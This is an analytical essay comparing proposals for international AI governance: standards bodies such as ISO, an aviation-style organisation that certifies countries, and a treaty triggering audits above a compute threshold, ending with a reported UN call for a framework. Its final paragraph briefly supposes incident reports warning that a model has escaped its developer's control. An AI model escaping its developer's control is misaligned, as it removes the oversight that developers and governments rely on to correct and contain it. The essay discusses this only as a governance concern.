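In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon of the Future of Humanity Institute argued for working through existing bodies such as ISO. They already have members, procedures and a place in trade law, while governments would need years to create a new agency. Cihon urged AI researchers to take part in these bodies and also to develop standards outside them that could later become international.

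Later events support the second suggestion more than the first. ISO's AI committee has published many standards but no limits for frontier models, while the British institute's testing software spread without a committee. Institutes could write and revise the tests, and ISO could later standardise the parts that have stopped changing.

#### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country's rules and regulator met international standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

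The idea comes from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well governments enforce them, but it cannot ground an airline. Individual countries impose the penalties. The United States, for example, assesses foreign aviation authorities. If an authority fails, its country's airlines cannot open new routes to the United States, which gives them a reason to press their government to improve.

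The plan would attach a similar penalty to AI standards while leaving inspections to national governments, which would not have to let foreign inspectors into their companies. It also has precedents outside aviation, such as FATF's grey list. But FATF found that countries often passed the right laws without changing what banks did, and an AI regulator could likewise satisfy auditors without changing what AI companies do.

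Enforcing the import ban would be harder than turning away a plane. If engineers use AI to design a car, write its software and manage its factory, a customs officer can't tell which country's model they used. The ban would also cover more of world trade as AI spread. Export controls on chips are more practical because chips are physical and few firms make the best ones. Under both measures, the United States and China would have to take part or be excluded by other countries, and few countries would be in a position to exclude either one.

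Ho and colleagues consider a similar organisation, modelled on ICAO, FATF and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They would have it set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance later. They worry mainly that it could not keep up with AI and that countries might see no reason to join. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so the companies' views were well represented, but both worries match the record of Codex and ISO.

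#### A conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty instead. It would set a threshold of computing power above which developers would face audits of their models, information security and management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development only if it found the risks unacceptable.

A threshold based on computing operations is easier to check than one based on capabilities, but it needs frequent revision as training becomes more efficient. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Any threshold in that range would cover models far less capable than today's best, so audits of most covered models would have to be simple.

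Much would depend on whether institutes had to show that a model is dangerous or developers had to show that it is safe, as some of the proposals demand. Tests are still immature, so they would rarely justify a pause in the first case or a release in the second. Drug law puts the burden on the company, but a drug company can run a trial that regulators accept as proof. Until AI developers have an equivalent, governments under the treaty would have to risk either allowing dangerous models or blocking safe ones, and governments in a race are likely to choose the risk that lets their own companies continue.

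#### The UN Secretary-General's call

Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. A year is very short for a treaty, since even WHO's voluntary code on infant formula took about two years from the meeting that requested it to the vote that adopted it.

Governments could meet the deadline with a shorter text that named a body to collect incident reports and set a date for agreeing on test methods. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, so a UN text would add most if both joined it, even on modest terms. Incident reports may be the easiest place to start, because both governments could use a warning that a model has escaped its developer's control, and neither would have to slow its companies down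 to receive it.
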